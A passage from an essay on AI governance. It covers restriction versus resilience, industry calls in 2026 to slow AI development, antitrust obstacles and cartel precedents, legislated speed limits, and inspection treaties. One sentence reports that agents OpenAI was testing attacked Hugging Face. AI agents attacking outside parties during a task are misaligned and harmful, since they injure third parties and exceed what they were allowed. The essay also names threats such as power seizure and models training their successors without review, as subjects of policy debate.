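But the calculation assumes that one user can cause the catastrophe alone and that the other 999 cannot prevent it. If the others can use their copies to find and repair the weakness first, spreading the model could lower the risk. The calculation also leaves out what the five might do to everyone else. If a single holder had a 1 per cent chance per year of using the model to seize power, restricting the model to that holder would be more dangerous than letting five have it.

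The right policy therefore depends on the danger. Companies can distribute a software fix within days, so resilience is a good policy for most software flaws. Nobody can protect eight billion people within days of a new virus's release, so the case for restricting AI that helps design one is much stronger. Even then, the restriction can be narrow. A government can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders without deciding who may own a computer.

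Bostrom's argument also holds only if the global police are safer than the dangers they prevent, and doubt about that is what makes a singleton worrying. A free society that recovers from repeated disasters has lost a great deal, but it can still change how it tries to prevent the next one.

### Rivals who agree to slow down

The calls to slow AI development in 2026 show this conflict in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training without asking anyone. In September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry pace itself and requested an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

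The economist Kaushik Basu explains in Mint why a company might not slow down alone, a problem game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement that both can trust, both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

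Competition law exists to prevent many such agreements. A promise to develop products more slowly could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation, and Holland & Knight think that existing American exemptions for joint research would protect it only in part. Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

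*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026) also discusses a European precedent. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that met to agree on safety could likewise settle on the least that all of them were willing to do.

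Officials gave the request for an exemption a cool reception. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, in a remark quoted by Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A moat here is whatever keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the government to publish guidance. One of them pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. (The Chamber represents businesses, and it chose the experts.)

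Cooperation on safety is often legal already. In 2014 the American authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, because it doesn't reveal their prices, output or plans to competitors. By the same reasoning, AI developers could warn one another about a newly discovered flaw. Deciding together when to release the next model is much harder to defend, because they compete partly on release dates.

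Congress could take decisions about advanced AI development away from the companies. Common Dreams reports that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. A public agency would be less likely than a cartel to serve the companies' interests, but its head would work for the president. The agency would give an administration that had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk another way to punish a developer that refused its requests.

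### A slowdown that nobody owns

A legislature could set the limit in a public law after hearing from the companies and their critics. Developers would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with one another, so they wouldn't need an exemption to discuss joint plans. The law could name the dangerous activity, such as letting a model above a tested level of ability train its successor without human review, and leave prices, customers and ordinary products alone. Developers would report separately to evaluators, who would publish only whether each had complied, so no developer would learn its rivals' plans.

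The law could protect the leading developers, depending on what it limited. Suppose the best developer is 8 points ahead of a follower on some measure of ability. A speed limit that lets everyone gain 3 points a quarter keeps the follower 8 points behind for as long as the limit lasts. A ceiling on ability lets the follower catch up once the leader reaches it. The leading developers would therefore have good commercial reasons to prefer a speed limit, and outsiders should be suspicious if they ask for one. Either kind of limit has to cover the models that developers use privately, or the leader could build a hidden advantage.

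The limit also needs an end date. If it expired after a year unless the legislature renewed it, its supporters would have to show each time that the danger remained. Under a permanent limit, the people it kept out of the market would have to show that the danger had passed, and they would have less money and fewer allies in government every year. Courts would need the power to hear appeals, and evaluators would need protection from dismissal by the executive.

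Dealing with China is the hardest part. Basu thinks the United States should seek an agreement with China but needn't race if it fails to get one. He points out that the United States, the only country to use atomic bombs in war, did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint followed once other countries had them. That is one case, and the years of restraint included the Cuban missile crisis, but it suggests that slowing down enough for a rival to catch up may be less dangerous than most governments assume.

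Countries could make an agreement on AI without creating a common authority. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles for years but had no authority over them. Inspectors could similarly check how large data centres use their chips without having access to the models, and each country would keep its own inspectors and its right to withdraw. Computing is easier to disguise than a missile, so inspectors would miss some violations. An agreement that either side can leave may also collapse when it matters most. An international agency with the power to prevent withdrawal would solve that problem, but it would have to be strong enough to overrule both of the world's leading AI powers.
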